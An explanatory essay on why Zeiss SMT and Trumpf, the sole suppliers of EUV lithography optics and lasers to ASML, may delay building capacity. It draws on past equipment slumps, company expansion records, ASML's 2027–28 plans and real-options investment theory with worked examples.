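# Why sole suppliers of lithography optics and lasers hesitate to add capacity, and what could make them build ahead of demand

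## The suppliers, the chip cycle and what under-investment means

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, far shorter than that of visible light. Chipmakers need it for the most advanced processors and memory chips, including those that run AI. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines. Two of its subsuppliers, the firms that make parts for its machines, currently have no substitute: Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor arm of the German optics group Zeiss, and Trumpf, a German maker of machine tools and lasers. If either firm makes too few parts, ASML makes too few machines and chipmakers expand more slowly than they would like. But production capacity for these parts takes years to build and has hardly any other use, and demand for chipmaking equipment has more than once collapsed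 soon after a boom. Whether this leads the two firms to build less than they should, and what would get them to build earlier, depends on how each earns its money, how deep the swings in demand go, and what "less than they should" means.

### What Zeiss and Trumpf make

The light in an EUV machine starts with a carbon dioxide laser from Trumpf. Its pulses hit tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turn each one into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers this light. An illuminator then shapes the beam and directs it at the mask, a plate that carries the chip's pattern. A last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern and projects it onto the wafer. The optics have to be mirrors because glass absorbs EUV light.

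Zeiss SMT makes the collectors, illuminators and projection mirrors. The illumination system alone has 15,000 parts and weighs 1.5 tons, according to ZEISS's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025). TRUMPF (2025) says its newest laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons.

Zeiss SMT and ASML depend on each other. Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of optical columns, the complete sets of optics for lithography machines, and ASML is its only customer for them. Economists call this a bilateral monopoly. ASML spent €4.4 billion at Zeiss SMT and its sister companies in 2025, up from €3.3 billion in 2023, and it owns 24.9 percent of the holding company above Zeiss SMT. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, only two places, Oberkochen and Wetzlar in Germany, can build the columns. Zeiss SMT also makes other products,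 including systems for photomasks and process control, but if it fills a hall with equipment for EUV mirrors and ASML's orders stop, it has no other buyer for the mirrors.

Trumpf also describes its EUV partnership with ASML as exclusive, but most of its sales come from other businesses. In the financial year that ended in June 2025, its EUV division took in €724 million, against €2.4 billion for machine tools and €1.2 billion for lasers, according to Machinery Market. Equipment India's *TRUMPF Orders Rise 7% as Sales Reach €4.34 Billion* puts group sales that year at €4.33 billion, so EUV made up about a sixth. Diversification gave Trumpf little protection in 2024/25, when machine tools, lasers, electronics and EUV all shrank. A slump confined to chips would leave most of the company intact, which might make it more willing to add EUV capacity, but its other businesses also compete with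 lithography for investment.

### How deep the swings go

In 2000 chipmakers could not get enough machines. ASML's *Annual Report 2000* describes demand that exceeded both the company's own production capacity and that of its supply chain. In July of that year Zeiss had no more high-grade lenses to sell, and ASML said that without such problems it could certainly have made 80 to 100 more systems that year, as Computable's *Capaciteitstekort bedreigt groei ASML* (2000) reported. (These were lenses for an older kind of lithography. EUV machines did not yet exist as a product.)

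Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment then fell 41 percent, from $47.7 billion in 2000 to $28.1 billion in 2001, according to figures from the trade association SEMI in Semiconductor Digest (2002). ASML sold 455 systems in 2000 and 197 in 2001, and it never sold more than 282 in a year from 2002 to 2009. A lens plant begun in 2000 to serve those 80 to 100 missing machines would have opened into a market where customers bought far fewer machines for the rest of the decade. Machine counts overstate how idle the plant would have been, because later models needed larger and more difficult optics. Even so, building a plant to meet the shortage would probably have been a mistake, although the shortage was real.

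The slump of 2008–09 was deeper. Equipment sales fell by 31 percent in 2008 and about 46 percent in 2009, or about 63 percent over the two years. The 2009 drop was the largest in any year since SEMI began its records in 1991, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMI announces year end forecast for chip equipment industry*. ASML's sales fell from €3.77 billion in 2007 to €1.60 billion in 2009, and the number of systems it sold fell from 260 to 70. Its gross margin shrank from 41 to 29 percent of sales, and it made an operating loss of €165 million.

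Annual totals understate how far sales fell in the downturn. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML results highlight industry malaise*, ASML's sales fell from €955 million in the last quarter of 2007 to €184 million in the first quarter of 2009. Silicon Semiconductor also reported that €83 million of the 2009 figure came from service and upgrades. ASML shipped just seven new machines that quarter, and service on old machines does little to help a firm that makes optics for new ones.

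Equipment sales then rebounded, rising 148 percent from $15.9 billion in 2009 to $39.5 billion in 2010 (SEMI, 2011). Suppliers whose plants take years to build cannot adjust capacity fast enough to match swings like that, up or down.

Later downturns have been milder. Equipment sales fell by 14 percent in 2013 (SEMI, 2014) and by 7 percent in 2019, to $59.8 billion (SEMI, 2020). Perhaps the industry has become steadier as chips have spread into more products, but two mild downturns are a small sample, and neither followed a boom like the present one. Equipment billings reached a record $48.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent on a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). In July, SEMI (2026) forecast $165.9 billion for 2026 and $229.5 billion for 2028. Billings for the first three quarters of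 2026 total about $126 billion, so the year will beat the forecast unless fourth-quarter sales fall almost a fifth below the third quarter's. A supplier could see these figures as a reason to build or as a repeat of the boom of 2000, with a slump to follow.

### Why swings grow further up the chain

Equipment sales swing more than chip sales do. In 2009, equipment sales fell by 46 percent and chip sales by only 10.5 percent, according to Gartner figures (domain-b, *Global semiconductor sales fell 10.5 in 2009*, 2010). The gap was narrower in 2001. Chip sales that August were 42 percent lower than a year earlier (Vision Systems Design, *Worldwide semiconductor sales slow to $10.49 billion in August 2001*, 2001), while third-quarter equipment shipments were down 55.6 percent (Vision Systems Design, *Worldwide semiconductor-equipment market dives 55.6%*, 2001). Because the gap varies so much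 between slumps, no fixed multiplier connects the two markets.

The main reason is arithmetic, and economists know it as the accelerator. A chipmaker buys machines for two purposes, to replace old ones and to expand:

machine orders = replacements + (machines needed per chip × planned change in chip output)

Replacement orders are steady. Orders for additional machines depend on the change in chip output, which is much more erratic than its level. Suppose chipmakers run 100 machines, each good for ten years, so they replace 10 a year. If they expect to sell 10 percent more chips, they want 110 machines and order 20, ten as replacements and ten as additions. A 10 percent rise in expected chip sales has doubled equipment orders. If chip demand is flat the next year, orders fall by half, back to 10. If it instead slips by 5 percent, chipmakers want about 105 machines, still have 100 after the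 year's retirements, and order 5.

Zeiss, one step further up the supply chain, sells one set of optics per machine, so its deliveries follow the number of machines, which goes from 10 to 20 and back to 10 in successive years. If Zeiss builds halls and polishing equipment for 20 sets a year, half of that capacity will stand idle a year later. If it builds for 15 and lets a queue form, it can deliver 15 sets in the boom year and 15 the year after. That covers the same 30 machines with a quarter less plant, but five of them arrive a year late. A queue in a boom therefore doesn't prove bad planning, and it may be the cheapest way to serve uneven demand. But Zeiss keeps the saving on plant, while the chipmakers bear most of the cost of the delay.

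Stocks of parts make suppliers' orders swing even more. Say ASML sells 100 machines a year and keeps three months' worth of optics in store, which is 25 sets. If it then expects to sell only 80, it needs only 20 sets in store and orders 75. A 20 percent drop in expected sales becomes a 25 percent drop in the supplier's orders. In a shortage, buyers may instead order more than they need, to get a better place in the queue, and cancel once supply loosens.

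Trumpf's accounts contain a hint of this. Revenue in its EUV division fell 23 percent in the year to June 2025, from €943 million to €724 million, although ASML's sales grew about 16 percent in calendar 2025. ASML may have been using up lasers it had in stock, or holding back orders before the switch to the new model, which Trumpf planned to start producing in series in 2026. The periods do not match exactly, and one year is weak evidence. By the summer of 2026, Trumpf was again reporting noticeable growth in EUV.

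### Three benchmarks for "too little"

A supplier under-invests if it has less capacity than it should by some benchmark. People who argue about Zeiss often use different benchmarks, out of three, without noticing. The first is the supplier's own profit, by which it under-invests if more capacity would have raised the profit it could expect when it decided. The second is the joint profit of the supplier and its buyers, here Zeiss or Trumpf together with ASML and the chipmakers. The widest is the value to society, which also counts what chip users gain beyond the price they pay and subtracts any harm the extra chips do.

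A simple rule shows how the benchmarks come apart. Let *c* be the cost of one more unit of capacity, *p* the chance that demand will need it, and *m* the gain if demand does. The unit is worth building when

*p* × *m* > *c*

The cost of a unit of capacity and the chance that demand comes are the same under every benchmark, but the gain differs. In an invented example, the unit costs 10. If demand comes, the supplier earns 20 from the unit, the supplier and its buyers together earn 50, and society as a whole gains 100. To maximize its own profit, the supplier should build only if the chance of demand is above 50 percent. The threshold falls to 20 percent for joint profit and 10 percent for society.

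Now suppose the chance is 30 percent. The supplier expects to earn 6 on an outlay of 10, so it declines to build. Its buyers would expect to gain 9 if it did build, more than the 4 the supplier would expect to lose. If they paid the supplier between 4 and 9 to build, both sides would be better off. If they can't agree on a payment, the chain under-invests even though nobody in it has miscalculated. Long-term contracts and prepayments are attempts to reach such an agreement.

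If the chance is 15 percent, the supplier and buyers together would expect to earn 7.5 on an outlay of 10, so no private contract between them can make the unit profitable. Society would still expect to gain 15, but the money to build the unit would have to come from outside the supply chain, in practice from governments. The numbers are made up, and the social gain could also be lower than the private one, for instance if the extra chips mostly helped one AI company take customers from another. The example shows that evidence for one kind of under-investment is not evidence for the others, and that each kind needs a different remedy.

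Zeiss's investment should be judged by what it could have known when it had to decide, some years before the lens shortage of 2000. Neither the sales ASML lost that year because of the shortage nor the slump of 2001 settles whether Zeiss had built too little by any of the three benchmarks.

### Unwilling or unable

A supplier that *will not build* could commit money to capacity now but chooses to wait. A supplier that *cannot build faster* has committed the money, or would gladly do so, but has to wait for buildings, special machinery and trained people. The two look alike from outside because ASML gets fewer parts than it wants in both cases. One way to tell them apart is that a supplier that was merely unwilling would deliver more parts by a given date if it received a firm order, fully paid in advance.

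Whether suppliers are unable or unwilling to add capacity depends on the date. In January 2010, as demand came back, ASML expected its first-quarter shipments to be somewhat restricted by long production lead times and the difficulties of introducing new products. No payment could have changed that within three months. In 2026, heise online's *Lithography systems* likewise attributed the limits on ASML's growth to the fact that it can raise output only gradually and relies on Zeiss and Trumpf to do so. But suppliers often can't raise output today because they decided not to build earlier. Staff moved into the first finished building of Zeiss's current expansion at Oberkochen four years after groundbreaking, so Zeiss's space in 2026 reflects what it was willing to start in 2022.

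Companies rarely draw the distinction in their statements. In its annual report for 2025, ASML warns that suppliers may be "unable or unwilling" to commit resources, but it is referring to research and development, not plant. It also names Zeiss's production capacity as a limit on the number of systems it can make, but this is a standing warning to investors. ASML printed nearly the same sentence in its report for 2009, when it sold 70 systems, down from 260 two years before, and Zeiss can hardly have been short of capacity for most of that year. The sentence therefore cannot show by itself that Zeiss's plant is full at any particular time, let alone that Zeiss has refused to expand it. In October 2026 ASML said that its supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor.

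## Company records: when Zeiss and Trumpf expanded

The dates when Zeiss and Trumpf started new buildings offer a rough test of whether they hesitate to add capacity. A firm that expands only when customers are already waiting should start building in booms and stop in slumps. Both firms have sometimes done this, but in the 2010s both also planned EUV halls before chipmakers were using the technology in volume.

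### Zeiss's two expansions at Oberkochen

Zeiss wanted to finish the earlier expansion in 2018. According to its announcement, *ZEISS invests an additional 60 million euros in the expansion*, it planned to spend more than €60 million on about 6,000 square metres of extra production space. The plan included a hall for a new generation of EUV optics, which Zeiss did not expect to be ready until the start of the 2020s. The industry now calls this generation High-NA and standard EUV machines low-NA. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics take in. A higher NA allows finer patterns.

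In July 2026, Intel became the first company to ship logic chips made in high volume on High-NA machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Zeiss had planned the hall at least eight years before the product reached volume use. A rush of orders for High-NA machines can't have prompted the project, though Zeiss presumably needed the space in the meantime to develop the optics and make the first sets. But the sum was small, at little more than 1 percent of Zeiss SMT's current annual sales. Demand also played some part. Hermann Gerlinger, who then ran the division, said that "positive market signals" in the preceding months had reinforced its commitment to invest.

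Building early didn't prevent shortages. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Zeiss has been a bottleneck for EUV machines before. When EUV became ready for mass production in the 2010s, chipmakers ordered more machines than the available capacity allowed. Demand exceeded supply again a few years later, during the pandemic chip boom.

Zeiss broke ground on its current expansion at Oberkochen in May 2022, after that second shortage had set in. Planning probably began in 2021, since ASML, which lends Zeiss SMT money for plant, signed the first of its two current loan facilities in September of that year. The project has around 25,000 square metres for production and related uses and is about four times the size of the earlier one. It looks like a response to a boom, and it came too late to ease the shortage. Staff moved into an office building in July 2026,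 according to ZEISS (2026). A company restaurant was to open soon, and further buildings would follow in stages, but the company gave no dates for them. More than four years after the groundbreaking, Zeiss had not yet announced the opening of a production hall in the new complex.

Zeiss kept building when the market weakened, but it has not had to build through a slump. In its half-year results of June 2026, the company described volatile conditions in the chip market followed by a strong recent upturn (ZEISS, 2026). Revenue at Zeiss SMT, its semiconductor division, still rose by 6 percent in the six months to March 2026, after rising by 23 percent in the previous financial year. ASML's purchases from Zeiss SMT also grew in both 2024 and 2025. With its main customer buying more each year, Zeiss had little reason to stop building. It is unknown whether Zeiss would continue if its sales halved,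 as ASML's did between 2007 and 2009.

These sales figures also make it unlikely that Zeiss had a large EUV plant idle in those years, but they don't rule it out, because revenue can grow through higher prices or more complicated optics while some equipment goes unused. Zeiss reported no idle plant in these announcements, but few companies would disclose that in a press release.

Zeiss is also building a multifunctional factory at Wetzlar, the other site that can make optical columns. Its July announcement does not give the factory's size or opening date. Some other projects in the announcement have little to do with EUV mirror supply. The division added 300 square metres of cleanroom at a research site in Roßdorf in autumn 2025, and its photomask business will move into new space in Jena.

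Demand for Zeiss's medical, industrial and consumer products had weakened by June 2026, when the group started a programme to save several hundred million euros a year within three years and said that it expected job cuts. Chief executive Andreas Pecher named the group's strong dependence on the semiconductor division, which brings in about 45 percent of revenue, as one of two fundamental challenges. Concern about this dependence might make management hesitate to invest more in lithography, or it might invest more because the division is growing. So far the semiconductor building projects have continued, and the group appears able to pay for them, with €9.5 billion of equity, about half of its balance sheet.

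### Trumpf's early plant and its slump

Like Zeiss, Trumpf decided to expand before EUV had reached mass production. In June 2015 it said it would spend €70 million on EUV buildings at its headquarters in Ditzingen, as *Trumpf Plans €70M EUV Facility in Ditzingen* (2015) reported. The buildings were to cover about 34,000 square metres, with production areas, cleanrooms and test zones, and an office block for 270 workers. Trumpf expected construction to take two years. The main user was a subsidiary founded only in late 2014 to develop and make the laser amplifiers for EUV light sources.

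Ten years later the company was cutting back. The main figures come from TRUMPF's *Konzernabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.07.2024 bis zum 30.06.2025* (2026), its group accounts for the year to June 2025. (The accounts give the change in EUV orders, from which the earlier year's figure follows.)

| € million | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV orders | about 830 | 794 |
| EUV sales | 943 | 724 |
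| Group operating profit | 501 | 59 |
| Group cash flow from operations | 643 | 456 |
| Group cash outflow for investment | 349 | 147 |
| Group free cash flow | 294 | 309 |
| Group net cash at year end | 418 | 533 |

Trumpf's group sales fell by 16 percent that year, and its investment fell by 58 percent. Operating profit fell much further than sales, partly because of restructuring costs, without which it would have been €230 million. *Trumpf’s annual sales drop 17% to €4.3 billion against previous year* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the chief executive, Nicola Leibinger-Kammüller, listed job cuts and reduced investment in new buildings among the company's responses to weak demand.

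The accounts also show why a slump in machine tools can affect the laser business that serves ASML. The family that owns Trumpf wants to stay independent of outside financiers, and the company's rule is to fund investment from operating cash flow as far as possible. In line with this rule, Trumpf cut investment by €202 million in 2024/25, when operating cash flow fell by €187 million, so free cash flow hardly changed. A bad year for sheet-metal machines therefore leaves less money for EUV halls, even if the outlook for chips is good.

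But Trumpf had the money to build another hall like the one in its 2015 EUV project, if it had seen a strong case for it. Its net cash grew during the slump and stood at more than seven times the cost of that project. If demand had not come, the loss would have been moderate. Trumpf charges its businesses 11 percent a year before tax for the capital they use, so a €70 million hall would have incurred a charge of €7.7 million a year, plus depreciation and upkeep, even if it stood empty.

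Trumpf's recent experience gave it reason to doubt such a case. For 2024/25 it had forecast strong growth in EUV orders, but they fell by 4 percent. It had also expected a sharp drop in EUV sales, and the actual drop was larger. If Trumpf had enlarged its EUV plant based on the order forecast, it would have had more unused capacity. The accounts do show one early sign of recovery. The ratio of EUV orders to EUV sales rose from 88 percent in 2023/24 to 110 percent in 2024/25, so the business was again taking in more work than it delivered.

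EUV slumped at the same time as Trumpf's other markets, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed to the investment cuts. The investment figure covers the whole group, and Leibinger-Kammüller did not say which buildings the company had postponed, so Trumpf may not have cut its investment in EUV.

Trumpf recovered faster than it expected. For 2025/26 it had forecast lower sales and flat or slightly higher orders. Instead, sales held steady and orders rose 7 percent to €4.5 billion, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Trumpf Sees Signs of Recovery*. Mikisch (2026) reported in *Trumpf ist wieder zurück in der Gewinnspur und verachtfacht seinen Betriebsgewinn* that the AI boom drove the business and that operating profit rose eightfold, which would put it near €470 million. Trumpf titled its annual report for the year "semicon".

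TRUMPF's workforce shrank from 17,750 to 16,960, partly because it sold its 3D-printing business. At Ditzingen, where the EUV buildings stand, the number of employees fell from about 5,900 to about 5,350, according to TRUMPF's figures for June 2026. In November 2026 the company was planning more than 200 additional jobs there for its chip business, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Maschinenbauer aus Ditzingen*. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Ausbildung bei Trumpf in Ditzingen* puts the number of new jobs at the site at about 150 by mid-2027.

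Trumpf cut several hundred jobs at the site and was hiring there again within about a year. It isn't clear how many of the people who left had worked on EUV lasers. If many had, Trumpf has lost experienced staff just as ASML wants more lasers and Trumpf is starting series production of a new model. The cuts may barely affect ASML if most of those people worked in machine tools or administration.

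### What ASML plans to build

ASML expects to make about 65 low-NA EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and had been considering another 30 percent for 2028, to about 110. In October 2026 it decided that this would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and it was looking for ways to go beyond the second increase, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters analysis, reported that the addition might be about a dozen machines. That would bring the total to roughly 122, nearly twice its 2026 output.

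The 30 percent increase for 2027 also applies to ASML's immersion machines, an older kind that prints with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. Zeiss makes the lenses for these too, so it has to match that increase as well as the EUV figures. It has to deliver its parts well before ASML ships the finished machines, so capacity for the 2028 machines must be running by 2027 or very early in 2028.

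Reuters' *ASML Determined Not to Become Chip Industry Bottleneck* (2026) reports that in April 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders the company would use "all possible means" to avoid being a bottleneck, as it had been early in the decade. Customers meanwhile kept raising their forecasts, and by October he was forecasting two years of shortage. A supplier that needs four years to put up a building can't adjust its capacity to expectations that change this much in half a year.

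The size of the shortage is uncertain because the estimate is based on what customers tell ASML they want, which may be more than they need. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it did not expect a lack of equipment to hold back its expansion. But TSMC has its own customers to reassure, and it may also have secured the equipment it needs, leaving other buyers short.

ASML is guarding against overcapacity as well. It now asks for large down payments, which its finance chief, Roger Dassen, described as "enough to hurt" a customer that later tries to cancel. The payments should discourage inflated orders and leave ASML with some money if demand collapses. Some customers have asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030, but ASML is not accepting them yet. Dassen said it did not want to sell out to the first customers and then have to turn others away. ASML is also still assessing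 whether it can supply the machines and whether customers will be ready for them. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies attributed the fall in ASML's valuation relative to earnings mainly to investors' scepticism about very high expectations for 2028 and 2029.

### Is Zeiss the limit?

In October, Fouquet told investors that ASML's supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor. His statement is better evidence of the present situation than the warning about Zeiss's capacity in ASML's annual report of February 2026, which seems to contradict it. He was talking about the shortage forecast for 2027 and 2028, whereas the warning is a standing one.

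Other facts support him. ASML hopes to get some of its additional output by assembling machines faster, which wouldn't help if it lacked the optics for them. ASML is itself short of space, since the first phase of its new manufacturing site in Eindhoven won't open until 2029. In August, a Zeiss executive told Bloomberg that Zeiss could scale up further if needed, as van Gerven reported. Han Dieperink, whose wealth management firm Aureus holds ASML shares, concluded that ASML itself was now the bottleneck.

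Still, Fouquet had a reason to say what he did, because investors would worry more about a bottleneck at another company, which ASML can't fix alone, than about one in ASML's own factory. But he also didn't blame a supplier, as a chief executive who has just admitted that he can't meet demand might be tempted to do.

Zeiss may have limited the size of ASML's plan even if it is not a "limiting factor" in carrying it out. ASML presumably asked Zeiss what it could deliver before announcing two increases of 30 percent. Suppose Zeiss had said it could deliver at most 110 sets of optics in 2028. ASML would then have planned for 110 machines, and Fouquet could truthfully say that Zeiss was not holding the plan back, even though Zeiss was the reason it stopped at 110. The dozen extra machines that ASML is now considering for 2028 are a better test of whether Zeiss is a constraint. If Zeiss can supply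 optics for them at such short notice, it either had spare capacity or can add some quickly in its existing halls. If ASML drops the idea, outsiders will want to know which company could not keep up.

### Months of machining

Another possible explanation for slow growth is that the work takes a long time, not that suppliers hesitate. High-NA optics are the clearest example. At about 12 tons, the projection optics are around seven times as heavy as those in a standard EUV machine, and they take up about seven times the space. They contain over 40,000 parts. Zeiss spends months machining the mirrors and checks them with a measuring machine in a vacuum chamber 5 metres by 10. The measuring machine has more than 100,000 parts and weighs over 150 tons, and a Zeiss manager called it the most complex machine the company had ever produced. He explained in Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global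 microchip production* that no such measuring technology existed when work on High-NA began, so Zeiss and ASML had to develop it alongside the optics.

More floor space and equipment allow Zeiss to work on more mirrors at once, although, as Tom's Hardware points out, more floor space doesn't shorten any of these steps. The number of sets in progress equals the number delivered per year multiplied by the time each one takes, in years. If a set of mirrors takes nine months, Zeiss needs about 49 sets in progress to deliver 65 a year, and about 64 to deliver 85. With about 30 percent more workstations, measuring capacity and trained people, it can deliver those 30 percent more sets.

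Long machining times explain why Zeiss can't respond to a surge in orders within a few months. They also make capacity more expensive, because each additional set of optics per year occupies equipment for longer. They don't explain why Zeiss didn't install more equipment several years earlier, a decision that matters more when production is slow.

Construction and permits could account for some of the delay. Zeiss had to apply to the local authorities for a permit to build its earlier extension, and presumably needed permits for the current one too. But in its July announcement, Zeiss did not explain why four years passed between the groundbreaking and the first move-in, or mention any trouble over permits. Trumpf thought in 2015 that it could build a larger area, including cleanrooms, in two years. The comparison is loose, because Trumpf's figure was a plan and making mirrors requires stricter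 conditions than making lasers, but it suggests that a determined company might have built faster. Zeiss may also have slowed the work when the market weakened, or planned from the start to open the buildings in stages as orders grew.

Skilled staff are the hardest limit to judge. Trumpf expects to need until mid-2027 to fill about 150 jobs, which suggests that staffing, as well as buildings, limits its output. It is unclear from Zeiss's announcements whether the company lacks opticians and precision engineers.

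Floor space is also a poor measure of how many more EUV machines an expansion will support. Zeiss says its investments focus on products including High-NA optics and systems for photomasks and inspection. High-NA optics are much larger than low-NA optics, so they may take up much of the 25,000 square metres without increasing ASML's output of low-NA machines.

### Firm orders and unbuilt halls

In the statements mentioned here, no manager of Zeiss or Trumpf says that the company expands only against firm orders. Frank Rohmund, who heads Zeiss SMT, said in July 2026 that the company was "investing proactively", which suggests the opposite. The Zeiss executive's remark that it could scale further "if needed" could refer to a binding order or just a higher forecast from ASML.

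Zeiss could hardly follow a firm-orders rule for new buildings. If it broke ground at the end of 2026 and construction took as long as last time, staff would move into the first building around the start of 2031. ASML isn't yet accepting orders even for 2029. Zeiss would therefore have to start a new complex before any chipmaker had placed a binding order for the machines it would serve, even during the strongest boom the industry has seen. The same was probably true when Zeiss broke ground at Oberkochen in 2022. The rule could work for equipment and staff in existing halls, where the wait is shorter.

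The biggest gap in these records is that they cover only what the companies built or announced. The press releases would read the same if Zeiss's management had considered a plan for 50,000 square metres in 2022 and settled for 25,000, if ASML had asked for more capacity and Zeiss had refused, or if Zeiss had offered more and ASML had declined to support it. Finding out whether any of this happened would require comparing the forecasts ASML gave its suppliers with the capacity they agreed to install and the proposals their boards turned down. Trumpf's remark about cutting new investment in buildings is a rare public trace of such a refusal, but it is unclear from the remark whether the buildings included an EUV hall.

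## Theory: why uncertain demand and long-lived plant favour waiting

A supplier can have a good reason to delay building a hall even when it expects the hall to make money. By waiting a year, it can see whether demand holds up before it spends money it can't get back. Economists call the gain from deciding later the option value of waiting. It exists only if the firm can still build later and the investment is irreversible, meaning the firm can't recover its money by selling the plant or using it for something else. Capacity for EUV optics comes close to meeting both conditions.

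Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that a firm making an irreversible investment that it could delay should count the lost chance to wait for better information as a cost. The rule usually taught in business schools omits this cost, because it tells firms to invest whenever a project's net present value is positive, meaning that its expected earnings, discounted to today, exceed its cost. Pindyck therefore considers the rule wrong for such investments. His example is a factory whose product's price will rise or fall sharply next year and then stay there. With different numbers, the example also fits a supplier in a boom that may not last.

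### Build now or next year

Suppose a plant costs 100 and has no resale value. If the boom lasts, which has a probability of 60 percent, the plant earns 16 a year for ever, starting next year. Otherwise it earns 4 a year. The discount rate is 10 percent, so an income of 1 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 10 today. The plant is therefore worth 160 in a lasting boom and 40 in a bust. The expected profit from building now is

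0.6 × 160 + 0.4 × 40 − 100 = 12

By the usual rule, the supplier should build. But it could also wait a year and build only if the boom lasts. It would then pay the 100 a year later, and its first earnings would also come a year later:

0.6 × (160 − 100) / 1.1 = 32.7

Waiting is better by 20.7 because the supplier avoids a loss of 60 in a bust. With a 40 percent chance of a bust, avoiding that loss is worth 24. In a boom, waiting costs the supplier a year's earnings but lets it pay for the plant later, for a net loss of about 5.5. With a 60 percent chance of a boom, this reduces the advantage of waiting by only 3.3.

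Several changes could remove the advantage of waiting. Each row of the table changes one number in the example and keeps the rest the same.

| Number changed | In the example | Makes building now as good as waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the boom lasts | 60% | 92% |
| Yearly earnings in a boom | 16 | 54 |
| Yearly earnings in a bust | 4 | 9.2 |
| Cost of the plant, now and next year | 100 | 54 |
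| Cost of the plant next year only | 100 | 138 |

Under the usual rule, the supplier should build if the boom has a better than even chance of lasting, but with the option to wait it needs to be 92 percent sure. The size of the boom matters little, because a supplier that waits misses only the first year of it. Even if boom earnings doubled to 32 a year, waiting would be worth 120 and building now 108. An extra 5 a year of earnings in a bust does as much to bring construction forward as an extra 38 a year in a boom. If the example is a fair guide, higher forecasts of AI demand will do little to hurry a supplier that still thinks a bust is possible, and protection against the bust would do more.

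The buyers could provide that protection through a guarantee that pays out only in a bust. It would make the supplier indifferent between building now and waiting if it were worth about 52 in today's money, or 57 if paid after a year. Since a bust has a 40 percent chance, the guarantee would cost the buyers 20.7 on average. In return they would get a year's output earlier, which would help them only in a boom. Together, the supplier and buyers would gain if that year's output were worth more than about 38 to the buyers, on top of what they pay for it (0.6 × 38 / 1.1 = 20.7). This is more than twice what the supplier would earn from it. Chipmakers may well value extra machines that highly in a severe shortage, but the two sides would still have to agree on how to divide the gain.

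The guarantee makes building now the better choice only because the supplier gets it for less than it is worth. If the supplier had to pay a fair premium of 20.7, building now would again be worth 12. Similarly, in Pindyck's example, the firm can hedge against price changes on a futures market at fair prices, and it is still better off waiting. A firm that cares only about its average profit would also wait in these examples, so the reluctance to build doesn't come from a dislike of risk.

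A government grant could have the same effect as a guarantee, but the amount needed depends on how long the offer stands. A grant of 20.7 is enough if the supplier can have it only this year. If the same grant will be available next year, the supplier can wait and still collect it in a boom, so the government has to offer about 46. Talk of more generous future support could even delay construction. Pindyck suggests that stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives or lower interest rates.

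### The investment threshold

In the example, a single year settles whether the boom will last. In real markets, uncertainty never ends. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a firm should invest if the value of the finished plant keeps rising and falling at random. The firm should wait until the value reaches a threshold above the cost. In the notation that Pindyck uses for the same problem, the threshold is

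*V*\* = *I* × *β* / (*β* − 1)

where

*β* = 1/2 − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √( [(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − 1/2]² + 2*r*/*σ*² )

*V* is what the plant would be worth today if it were already running, and *V*\* is the lowest value at which the firm should invest. *I* is the cost of the plant, and *r* is the riskless interest rate. The volatility *σ* is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in *V*. The payout rate *δ*, which measures what the firm loses by waiting, is the return investors require from the plant minus the growth they expect in its value. In the simplest case, it is the plant's yearly earnings as a share of its value. *β* is a number greater than 1 calculated from *r*, *σ* and *δ*. As volatility rises, *β* falls towards 1 and *V*\* rises.

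With a riskless rate of 4 percent, the formula gives these thresholds, as multiples of the plant's cost:

| Volatility | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

A firm facing 20 percent volatility and a 4 percent payout rate should wait until the plant is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel get the same multiple with a riskless rate of 2 percent, no expected growth and volatility of about 14 percent, lower than the stock market's. The right to build a plant that would just break even today is then worth a quarter of the plant's cost.

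It is hard to say which row of the table applies to Zeiss or Trumpf. ASML's sales fell by more than half between 2007 and 2009, but the value of a plant depends on its earnings over decades and should swing much less than one year's sales. The formula also assumes that a fall in value does not tend to reverse, yet equipment sales more than doubled in the year after the 2009 slump. A supplier that plans beyond the cycle may therefore face less uncertainty than the sales figures suggest.

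Companies can behave roughly as the formula prescribes without knowing it. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (Pindyck, 1986) notes that managers often demand returns far above their cost of capital, and suggests that they may be using the wrong method to get close to the right answer. There is also some evidence that the theory describes real decisions. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* rejected the simple net-present-value rule and found that the theory fitted the capacity choices of Canadian copper mines.

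### How much capacity to hold

So far this section has considered when to build a plant of a given size. Pindyck's 1986 model determines how much capacity a firm should have if it can add a little at a time but can never sell any. In one of his cases, a firm that knew future demand for certain would install 1.5 units. With demand volatility of 10 percent a year it would install 1.0, with 20 percent 0.67, and with 40 percent 0.15. Uncertainty makes each installed unit more valuable, since the firm can use it in good years and leave it idle in bad ones, but it raises the value of the option to wait even more, so the firm installs less.

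The firm in this model adds capacity in bursts, and only when demand rises above its previous peak. If ASML's machine sales are the measure of demand, a supplier that had built for the 2000 peak would have added nothing for the rest of the decade. The model also predicts that a firm that has built cautiously will keep its plant full through a moderate slump.

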